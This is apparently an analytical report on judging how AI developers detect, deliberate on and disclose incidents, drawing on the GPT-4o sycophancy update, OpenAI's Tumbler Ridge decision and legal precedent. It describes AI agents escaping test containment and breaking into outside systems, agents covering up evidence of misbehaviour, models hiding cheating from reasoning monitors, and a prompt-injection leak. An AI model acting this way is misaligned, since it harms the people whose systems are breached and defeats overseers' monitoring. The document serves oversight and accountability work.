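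These cases can't show how much reporting an incident harms a company's reputation, because the incidents were too different. OpenAI's agents had attacked a well-known company, and OpenAI was the first to disclose, so it would probably have drawn a strong reaction however it broke the news. Together with the experiments, the cases suggest that reporting an incident usually does more harm than if it had never become public, but less than if someone else had exposed it. Anything that makes exposure more likely, such as regular audits or legal protection for whistle-blowers, therefore makes reporting a better choice.

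### Databases built from news reports

Researchers who want to compare developers often turn to public databases of AI incidents. Two of the best known, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, draw largely on news reports. Before an incident becomes an entry, somebody usually has to notice it, somebody has to make it public and a news outlet has to cover it. A developer that searches its own logs and publishes what it finds will get more of its incidents into the database. Invented figures show how far this can distort a comparison:

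| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents that anyone noticed | 8 | 8 |
| Incidents that became public | 8 | 2 |
| Incidents in the news, and so in the database | 6 | 1 |

Developer A had half as many incidents as Developer B but six times as many entries, so a customer who chose the developer with fewer entries would pick the worse one.

One entry in the monitor, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, has this problem because its summary names OpenAI and Anthropic, which had come forward, but not Google or Meta. The AI-generated summary also conflicts with the entry's AI-generated note. The summary describes agents hacking outside companies' systems, but the note classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm or incident is described. Researchers who counted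 only incidents would leave this event out.

Totals also depend on how a database groups events. The Google, Meta and Anthropic breaches in Irregular's tests could count as one incident if grouped by cause, three if grouped by developer, or seven if grouped by organisation breached.

News coverage also depends on the kind of harm. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the television networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. They estimated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. An agent that breaks into a company is a more dramatic story than a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their medicines, so databases built from news reports probably undercount failures like the chatbot's.

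These databases are still useful for finding cases and learning what can go wrong. They would be more useful for comparing developers if each entry recorded how the incident became public. A developer that reported most of its own incidents has shown that it looks for them and admits them, even if its list is long. If nearly all of a developer's incidents became public through victims or journalists, an evaluator should ask whether the company failed to find them or chose not to disclose them.

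## Judging the response by how the developer deliberated

In responding to an incident, a developer has to decide whether to take a warning seriously, what to switch off and whom to tell. An evaluator can judge those decisions by how the developer made them. The argument for giving this more weight than harm or public reaction runs as follows:

1. A judgement of a developer's handling should depend on what the developer could know and control.
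2. Harm and public reaction depend on much that the developer could not know or control.
3. A company tends to make decisions in its next incident the way it made them in the last one.
4. An evaluator should therefore give the most weight to how the developer made its decisions.

### Testing the premises

Almost everyone would agree that a judgement should depend on what the developer could know and control. What it could know has to include whatever it would have found with reasonable effort, because what a company can know depends partly on how hard it looks. The principle applies less strongly to compensation, which can reasonably depend on the harm done.

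Plenty of evidence shows that harm and public reaction depend on things other than how the developer deliberated. A spam filter can stop a false tip from reaching the police, and a busy news week can draw attention away from a breach. However, what outsiders see of a company's process also depends partly on luck, such as whether an employee talks to a reporter or a judge unseals a file.

There is less evidence that a company's way of deciding carries over from one incident to the next. Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does Decision Process Matter?*, followed 52 strategic decisions at 24 companies. Decisions worked out better when managers gathered and analysed information, and worse when they pushed hidden agendas. This supports a link between process and results, although the study relied on managers' own judgments of success and concerned business strategy rather than emergencies. It also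 doesn't show that a company that decides well once will do so again. That is more likely if the good decision came from something lasting, such as a rule about who may stop a test, than if it came from one stubborn engineer who might leave.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that outsiders can see enough of the process to judge it. If the only evidence is the company's own announcement, evaluators will end up grading the company's writing. So evaluators should give the process more weight when they have better evidence about it.

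### What good deliberation consists of

A developer hasn't really chosen how to respond to an incident if it considered only one option. For example, if staff learn that an agent they are testing may be inside a stranger's server, they could shut down every agent, cut the network connection for that one test, or let the agent run and monitor it to find out what it is doing.

The developer should also hear from people who disagree, and their objections have to reach whoever makes the decision. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known of the engineers' objections.

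Asking someone to play the critic is a poor substitute for real disagreement. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member was told to argue the other side.

Developers who deliberate well also state what nobody knows yet. "The agent reached one server, and nobody has checked the other forty runs" is a better summary than "the agent reached one server", because people who read it know what to do next.

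Somebody should write down the reasons for a decision when it is made. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. Employees who describe a decision after an incident can make the same mistake without meaning to deceive.

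Finally, one named person should decide. Otherwise a dozen people can each assume somebody else has called the victim, and an investigator won't know whom to ask. A full assessment of the process would also cover how the developer detects incidents, contains them and checks its corrections.

### What accountability does to decisions

Evaluators affect the developers they assess, because people decide differently when they expect to be judged. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for the results.

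Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared accountability for procedure with accountability for results in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*. People who expected to justify their procedure gave better-calibrated judgements than people who were accountable to nobody, meaning that the probabilities they stated were closer to how often the events occurred. Accountability for results did not improve calibration, and it made judgements more erratic.

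In a related experiment, reported in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw had participants put money into a product that then did badly, and asked them to allocate more. Participants who expected their decision process to be assessed were less inclined to put more money into the failing product. A developer that has publicly defended a release may be similarly inclined to keep defending it.

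However, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that expecting to have to explain oneself encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about the process rather than a particular result. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves to a position tend to look for justifications.

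Staff at an AI developer often work under the wrong conditions for careful deliberation. They may know that their executives want to release a model, and they may have to explain themselves only after something has gone wrong. A regulator would bring them closer to the right conditions by announcing in advance what it will ask about any incident.

Later studies found further limits to the benefits of process accountability. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people predict a quantity from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue added to or subtracted from the answer, but it lost its advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Incidents are often more like the second, harder task, since an odd log entry may matter only when a password is also missing.

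*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest contrary evidence. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time.

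A forecaster in a tournament learns the answers to many questions and can adjust. An AI developer has few serious incidents, and chance strongly affects how each one ends, so it can't learn from results nearly as fast. But the study is a good reason to keep considering outcomes where a long record exists. Forecasters in the tournament who were held accountable for their process also shared knowledge that helped other people forecast. This matters for safety because a developer that explains its mistakes can help its competitors avoid them.

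### Why Delaware judges look at process

American corporate law has relied on a version of the process standard for decades. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, review most decisions by company directors under the business judgment rule. Judges presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Shareholders can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise, the court will almost never ask whether the decision was wise.

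Judges say they show this restraint because they are not business experts and they see the decision after it has gone wrong. William Allen, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, added in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996) that directors receive only a small share of the profit when a risky decision succeeds. If they had to pay for the losses whenever one failed, they would avoid risks that shareholders would want them to take.

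Looking at process can also count against the decision-maker. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, 48% above its last closing price. They had met for about two hours, listened to a 20-minute presentation and seen no study of the company's value. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the price looked generous. Many lawyers thought the ruling too harsh, and in 1986 Delaware let companies exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or bad-faith ones.

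The business judgment rule applies when directors make a decision. When they fail to notice a problem, the relevant law comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

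In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after listeria in its ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It counted the missing discussion against the directors, so keeping no records would not have protected them.

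An evaluator of AI developers can share the courts' caution about hindsight but apply a stricter standard. *Caremark* liability requires bad faith, so a board can avoid it even if its reporting system works badly. That may be sensible when directors face personal liability, but a hospital deciding whether to give a company's agents access to its records can ask for much more. Directors also owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to strangers whose servers an agent might enter. Delaware courts can order a company to hand over documents, which most outside evaluators cannot do.

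### The GPT-4o update

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is a useful case because OpenAI described its own deliberation. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good before launch, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), but no launch test measured it. OpenAI released the update because the test users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

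The testers' doubts were a warning sign, so the decision to launch despite them is part of how OpenAI handled the incident. The decision-makers heard those doubts but seem to have weighed them badly. Users' approval of a model is poor evidence that it isn't flattering them, because people often enjoy flattery. The A/B test was likely to go well whether or not the update had this fault, so a good result should have done little to reduce concern. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so user approval helped shape the model before it was used to justify the release.

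OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have kept the update limited to a small group for another week while someone worked out what was bothering the testers. The company later said it planned to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback, which would create such an option.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. He is probably right, but the mistake is easier to see after the update failed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every version, ignoring a vague complaint would have been more reasonable.

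The response after launch was much better. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) as a quick, partial fix while staff prepared a complete one. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

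OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, listed changes the company would make to training and safeguards. The fuller account explained how the launch decision had gone wrong and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good. The admission is fairly credible because it made OpenAI look worse and outsiders would probably not have learned of the testers' doubts otherwise. But the account attributes decisions only to "we", and nobody outside the company can tell who made the launch decision or what they wrote down at the time.

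### The Tumbler Ridge decision

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six victims died at the local secondary school, and her mother and half-brother died at home. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account. People then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to law enforcement. The reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". The company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect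 months ago*.

Much of the rest comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* points out that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources.

Accounts differ on who decided against a referral. Fortune (2026) attributes the decision to the group of employees, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a more serious allegation. In lawsuits filed in September, people who were at the school claimed that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They claimed that the public relations team, under Chris Lehane,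 overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision.

In one of the complaints, the plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigations and legal teams reported to him, but in the statement NPR quoted he did not name the person who decided.

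British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, says the province bases the claim on whistle-blowers who spoke to the Journal. The lawsuit therefore adds less evidence than it seems to, because even dozens of lawsuits that repeat one newspaper's sources don't independently confirm the claim.

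### The debate and the threshold

Parts of the debate look sound. The alert reached human reviewers, they considered a referral, and employees who wanted to call the police apparently said so. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the decision-maker heard their full case or recorded any reasons. It is also unclear whether anyone considered what Van Rootselaar might do after the ban. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

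A group can debate well and still decide badly if it applies a bad rule. OpenAI's rule required a risk to be both credible and imminent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the company's lawyers say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If so, the reviewers could have been right that she was dangerous even if whoever overruled them was right that the case didn't meet that standard.

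O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. This suggests that the threshold mattered more than how anyone interpreted the messages, though it is also convenient for the company to blame a rule it has already changed.

The date of the change matters because, if OpenAI loosened the rule before the shooting, it found the weakness before a disaster exposed it. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would put that work before the attack. But Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer.

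OpenAI also deliberated about the rule itself. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying the Journal's reporting, describes a meeting in summer 2025 at which staff from several departments used about ten cases to work out when to contact the police. Investigators wanted far more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company noted that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Working from real cases was sensible, and both sides had a serious point.

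Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user will carry out an attack, *s* the chance that a warning would let the police prevent it, and *L* the number of people it would kill. A referral then saves *p* × *s* × *L* lives on average. If *p* is 1 in 500, *s* is 1 in 4 and *L* is 8, that is 0.004 lives, or one life for every 250 referrals. Many people would accept 250 police visits to save a life, even if nearly all of the visits were to people who would never have attacked anyone. If *p* is instead 1 in 50,000, saving a life takes 25,000 visits, and far fewer people would accept that. Debating a single account cannot settle how large *p* is or how much loss of privacy is acceptable to save a life.

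Some critics would rather not widen police referrals. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) favours openness about what companies do. That would at least let outsiders debate the threshold for referral before another attack.

Another case from the same report tests whether an evaluator is judging the process or the outcome. A teenager in Texas asked ChatGPT to role-play him shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence since. Based on public information, the warning signs in Texas were at least as specific as those in Tumbler Ridge. Anyone who condemns the Tumbler Ridge decision for how it was made should probably condemn the Texas one too, even though no known deaths followed it.

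Altman's apology in April for not alerting the police doesn't show whether the original decision was reasonable, because a decent person might apologise even for a reasonable decision if it ended in eight deaths.

More evidence may emerge from the courts. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret and ordered the parties to file largely unredacted complaints on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The conversations can show what information OpenAI's reviewers had, but judging how they deliberated will also require internal messages and policies. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order to produce documents from British Columbia's privacy commissioner,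 whose office had sought them to learn about the company's policies and practices.

If the reports about Tumbler Ridge are right, experienced staff in both OpenAI cases had a concern that did not fit the company's formal measure, and the company followed the measure. OpenAI promised on 2 May 2025 to take such concerns more seriously when launching models, and about a month later a different group of employees had to decide whether to call the police. The cases are a reason to check whether a lesson learned in one part of a company has reached the others, though two are too few to establish a habit.

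### Records written for the evaluator

The most worrying objection to the process standard is that companies can stage a good process. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors were increasingly checking organisations' systems of control rather than the work itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. The paperwork may then have little to do with the work, or it may make the work worse because people start doing whatever is easiest to document.

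An AI developer could fake deliberation fairly easily by holding a meeting after the real decision, inviting a critic who is unlikely to object, and filing tidy minutes. Even an unsupported explanation can be persuasive, as the experiment with the politician's confession showed.

Suppose that 80% of developers with good handling can produce a file that records dissent and reasons, compared with 30% of developers with poor handling (again, invented figures). An observer who starts undecided and sees such a file should put the chance of good handling at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If another 40% of the poor handlers can fake one, the chance falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, which makes the file no better as evidence than a single harmless incident.

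Because a developer can stage its deliberation, it is best to rely on the features of the process that are hard to fake. Messages that several people sent at the time are hard to forge, particularly if some of those people have since left and can contradict the company. A decision that delayed a profitable launch is better evidence than a statement that the company takes safety seriously. The possibility of staging is a reason to examine the process more closely, and to give it less weight when the company controls all the evidence. It does not make harm or public reaction more reliable as evidence, since companies can also conceal harm and manage publicity.

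### Delay and bad aims

Deliberation can also waste time. While a committee discusses whether an agent has entered a hospital's network, the agent may be copying records. But speed is part of a good process, and a company can do much of its thinking beforehand, such as deciding who may disconnect an agent without asking anyone. Stopping a test by mistake usually loses a few hours of work. Calling the police about an innocent teenager is harder to undo, so it deserves more thought.

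A careful process can also serve bad aims. Executives could consider every option, listen to every objection and keep excellent records while working out how to hide a breach from its victims. The allegation about Lehane's team describes this kind of failure. If it were true, the company's fault would be weighing its image against the risk of a shooting, and a longer discussion would not have helped.

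Delaware law deals with this by requiring good faith and loyalty as well as care. An evaluator likewise has to ask whose interests the developer was trying to protect. Good records help, because the reasons recorded for a decision also show whose interests counted. But the evaluator still has to judge whether those reasons were acceptable, and cannot do so by looking at procedure alone.

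## Eight criteria for the quality of the process

No agreed standard exists for rating how well an AI developer handles an incident. These eight criteria combine advice from computer security, methods some software companies use to review their own failures, and recent work on AI agents. Someone else could reasonably draw up a different list.

Most of these criteria come from NIST, which replaced its 2012 guidance in April 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). When NIST wrote the old version, incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they learn them. It is written for organisations that want to improve their own work and gives outsiders no way to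 score that work. It also mostly assumes an outside attacker, whereas an AI developer may be dealing with its own agent.

Another source is the blameless postmortem, which Google's engineers described in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A postmortem is a written record of an incident, its effects, what staff did about it, its causes and the follow-up work. "Blameless" means that reviewers assume everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They then ask what led a sensible person to make the mistake. Hospitals and airlines used this approach earlier, because people who expect punishment tend to hide errors.

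Two other sources deal with AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what can cause an agent to do harm and which records an investigator needs. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, published the questions it thinks an investigation of a misbehaving agent should answer.

| Criterion | Question | Sign of good practice | Sign of bad practice |
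|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did the developer's own monitoring find the problem, and how soon? | An alert reaches staff within hours of the first odd action | A victim or a journalist finds the problem first |
| Escalation | Did the warning reach someone with the authority to stop the activity? | An engineer phones the person on call, who can shut down the test | The warning sits in a chat channel for a week |
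| Deliberation | Did the decision-maker weigh several options, hear objections and record reasons? | Notes from the time include the objections and what nobody knows yet | Someone writes tidy minutes after the result is known |
| Containment | Did the response fit the worst plausible reading of the evidence? | Staff disconnect every agent with the same access until they have checked them all | Staff stop one agent and assume the others are fine |
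| Notification | Did affected parties get a warning they could act on? | The victim hears which passwords to change on the day the developer identifies it | The victim reads about the breach in the news |
| Investigation | Did the developer look for earlier related events and organisational causes, and preserve the evidence? | Investigators search old logs and interview managers | The inquiry stops at "human error" |
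| Disclosure | Is the public account complete, and does the developer correct it openly? | The developer publishes a dated correction next to the original claim | The developer quietly edits its post |
| Correction | Does each fix have an owner, a deadline and a later check? | Someone outside the team tests the fix three months later | The developer promises to "strengthen safeguards" |

### Detection

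Nelson and colleagues recommend constant monitoring of networks, software, staff activity and outside suppliers. They urge organisations to look for incidents early, because the signs may be more obvious later but the damage may be much larger. Google's engineers treat a monitoring failure as enough reason by itself to write a postmortem. If a person finds by chance a problem that an alarm should have caught, the developer should also explain why no alarm caught it.

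Time to detection depends on when the incident began, which can be hard to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the start of the Hugging Face intrusion at 9 July 2026 and reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. But according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been breaking into other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, without anyone realising what they were doing. An evaluator should count from the earliest known related event, which here makes the delay more than two months instead of about a week.

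A developer that first hears of an incident from a supplier, as Meta did from Irregular, doesn't meet this criterion, but it can earn credit for escalation by acting on the message quickly. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report suspected incidents and to take those reports seriously.

Outsiders can also test a developer's monitoring before anything goes wrong. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, took part in another three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A company that invites such attacks and fixes what they expose has better grounds to trust its monitoring than one whose monitoring has never raised an alert, so these findings aren't a reason to rate either company lower.

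### Escalation

Security staff use the word "escalation" in different ways. For Nelson and colleagues, it generally means putting more resources or time into a response, while "elevation" means involving more senior managers. This criterion is mainly about elevation.

They recommend a written policy that sets out who may disconnect or shut down systems. They also suggest judging urgency by factors such as how important the affected system is, how far the activity has progressed and whether the organisation can recover from it. Such a policy helps a junior engineer who sees something odd at 3 a.m. and would otherwise have to guess whether to wake an executive. Blameless reviews also help, because the person best placed to raise the alarm is sometimes the one who set up the test wrongly.

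To check escalation, an evaluator needs to know when somebody first noticed the problem and when a person who could stop it found out. Other criteria cover what that person did next. The testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update seem to have reached the people who decided to launch it, so OpenAI's mistake in that case was in its deliberation.

### Deliberation

This criterion draws more on research into dissent, hindsight and accountability than on security guidance. Nelson and colleagues do recommend that organisations consider privacy, safety and other risks as well as security when making decisions during an incident. They also recommend that organisations record what they do during an investigation and protect those records from alteration. Developers should record and protect their reasons for decisions in the same way.

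Blameless postmortems leave out names to protect engineers, but this can also hide which executive overruled them. Developers can largely avoid this by giving job titles, as in "the head of security rejected the request to stop the test". An engineer who mistyped a setting needs protection more than a senior manager who decided to keep a dangerous system running.

### Containment

Nelson and colleagues recommend setting priorities by an incident's scope and likely impact, among other factors. This criterion goes further by asking developers to prepare for the worst plausible reading of the evidence, because early evidence about an agent is usually incomplete and stopping the agent often does little harm.

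Suppose that shutting down a test would waste $10,000 of work, and that letting a real intrusion continue would do $1 million of damage (both figures are invented). Shutting down is then worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion is above 1% (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If the agent also runs a service that customers depend on, and stopping it would cost $300,000, the threshold rises to 30%. The word "plausible" matters because a developer that acted on every alarming theory would have to keep shutting down its systems.

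Security teams sometimes redirect an intruder to an isolated copy of a system so that they can study its methods. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems, and they advise consulting lawyers first. AI developers usually have less reason to wait. They can stop the agent and later restart the model from a saved point to see what it does, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after the GitHub attack. This works only if the developer has recorded enough to recreate the situation.

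It also helps to decide how long each measure should last. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts two weeks, and a permanent solution. Without a set duration, staff may lift a restriction too early because it is inconvenient, or come to treat a crude workaround as the final fix.

### Notification

Nelson and colleagues also separate notification from public communication, so a developer can meet this criterion without announcing anything. Google may have done that, but to judge this, outsiders would need to know when it contacted the three companies and what it told them.

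A useful warning includes what the agent reached, when, and what the recipient should check. It may be the only warning the recipient gets. For example, two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. The developer can send the warning before it has all the facts, as long as it labels its early findings as preliminary and follows up. Nelson and colleagues similarly suggest procedures for an initial notification followed by regular updates.

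An evaluator should time notification from when the developer identified the affected party, or could have done so with reasonable effort. Starting earlier would penalise the developer twice for slow detection, which the criterion for detection already covers. In the Hugging Face case, The Decoder reports that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face until it knew this. Some laws set deadlines for telling the authorities, but a company can meet them and still warn a victim too late to protect its data.

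### Investigation

An investigation has to establish how far the incident went. Nelson and colleagues advise looking for signs of the incident on potential targets as well as known ones, because a superficial search may let it continue elsewhere unnoticed. For an AI developer, this includes checking earlier test runs that used the same model, supplier or set-up.

METR's questions go beyond ordinary security work because the investigator also has to explain the intruder's behaviour. According to The Decoder's summary, they cover which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They also cover whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model worked together, and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances.

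A harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model was working against its developer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers investigating worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. An agent that deletes a log file, for example, may have been hiding something or clearing space on a full disk. Investigators could replay the situation with plenty of free space. If the agent still deletes the file, the disk-space explanation looks much weaker. A developer that announces either explanation without such a test hasn't finished investigating.

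Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to tools. Contextual factors are features of the situation, such as an unclear request or more access than the task needs. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

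One incident can have causes in more than one group. In one example, an agent reads a web page that contains malicious instructions and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the agent's poor filtering of what it reads is a system factor. The developer could filter inputs better, block such pages, or both. Investigators who stopped at the first cause they found would miss one of these fixes.

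None of the three groups directly covers how managers run the company. For that, investigators can use the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, which sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision and organisational influences. For example, in the Google breach, Gemini's guess of a real company's password was the unsafe act, and the test's connection to the live internet was a condition that made it dangerous. A supervisor could have checked the connection beforehand. At the organisational level, if Sabin's source is right, the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Teaching Gemini not to guess passwords would not resolve that disagreement before the next test.

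All of this depends on records. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep three kinds and give them to investigators on request:

- logs of the agent's activity
- documentation of the system, along with access to it
- information about the tools the agent used

Public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Without that reasoning, outsiders may know that a malicious instruction worked but not why.

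Nelson and colleagues recommend sending log data continuously to a small number of dedicated servers and preserving evidence of where each record came from. AI agents make this more urgent. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to edit its own logs.

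Developers also need to keep records long enough to find incidents they missed at first. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth breach, in which an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside system in January. Anthropic found it only because it still had transcripts from about seven months earlier. If it had routinely deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would probably never have known about the breach, and its safety record would have looked better.

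An outside report doesn't automatically satisfy this criterion, because it may cover only part of the incident. METR's August report on OpenAI, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, focused on 7–13 July and left out earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process.

### Disclosure

A complete public account gives the dates the incident began and the developer noticed it, the model version, the number of affected parties, the causes and the questions still open. If the developer withholds something, it should say what kind of information it is withholding and why. Nelson and colleagues add that public updates should explain what the organisation is doing to recover and prevent a recurrence. Most disclosures in Manifold's ledger would fail this criterion because they lack a full account of the root cause.

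METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner. So a short first statement can be good practice if the developer labels it as incomplete and publishes the rest later.

Anthropic's handling of the January breach is a good example of an open correction. On 30 July, the company had described three incidents. It later explained that it had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the search had missed a set from tests with internet access. It then described the January breach as a fourth incident. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the error, but the gap in the original search was a flaw in its investigation. It noticed the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, so it isn't clear that it would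 have found them without an outside inquiry.

### Correction

Google's postmortems list follow-up tasks, each with an owner and a tracking number, so that colleagues can see whether the work is finished. Nelson and colleagues likewise recommend recording the status and expected time frame of every assigned action. They also recommend monitoring restored systems to check that the restoration worked, and a developer should do the same with a retrained model. METR asks a harder question, whether the planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

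A fix can remove the signs of a problem without solving it. Baker and others, cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat can lead it to hide its bad behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would then raise fewer alarms even though the cheating continued. The later check therefore has to test what the model does, preferably in situations that its developer did not use in training.

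The check also has to include enough replays. If a developer replays an incident 20 times after a fix and the fault never recurs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean replays, and even a 1% rate would be high for an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day.

Until somebody has done a check like this, an evaluator should mark the criterion as unknown at best. The same applies to OpenAI's promise to improve its incident response after the Hugging Face intrusion.

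### What existing ratings measure

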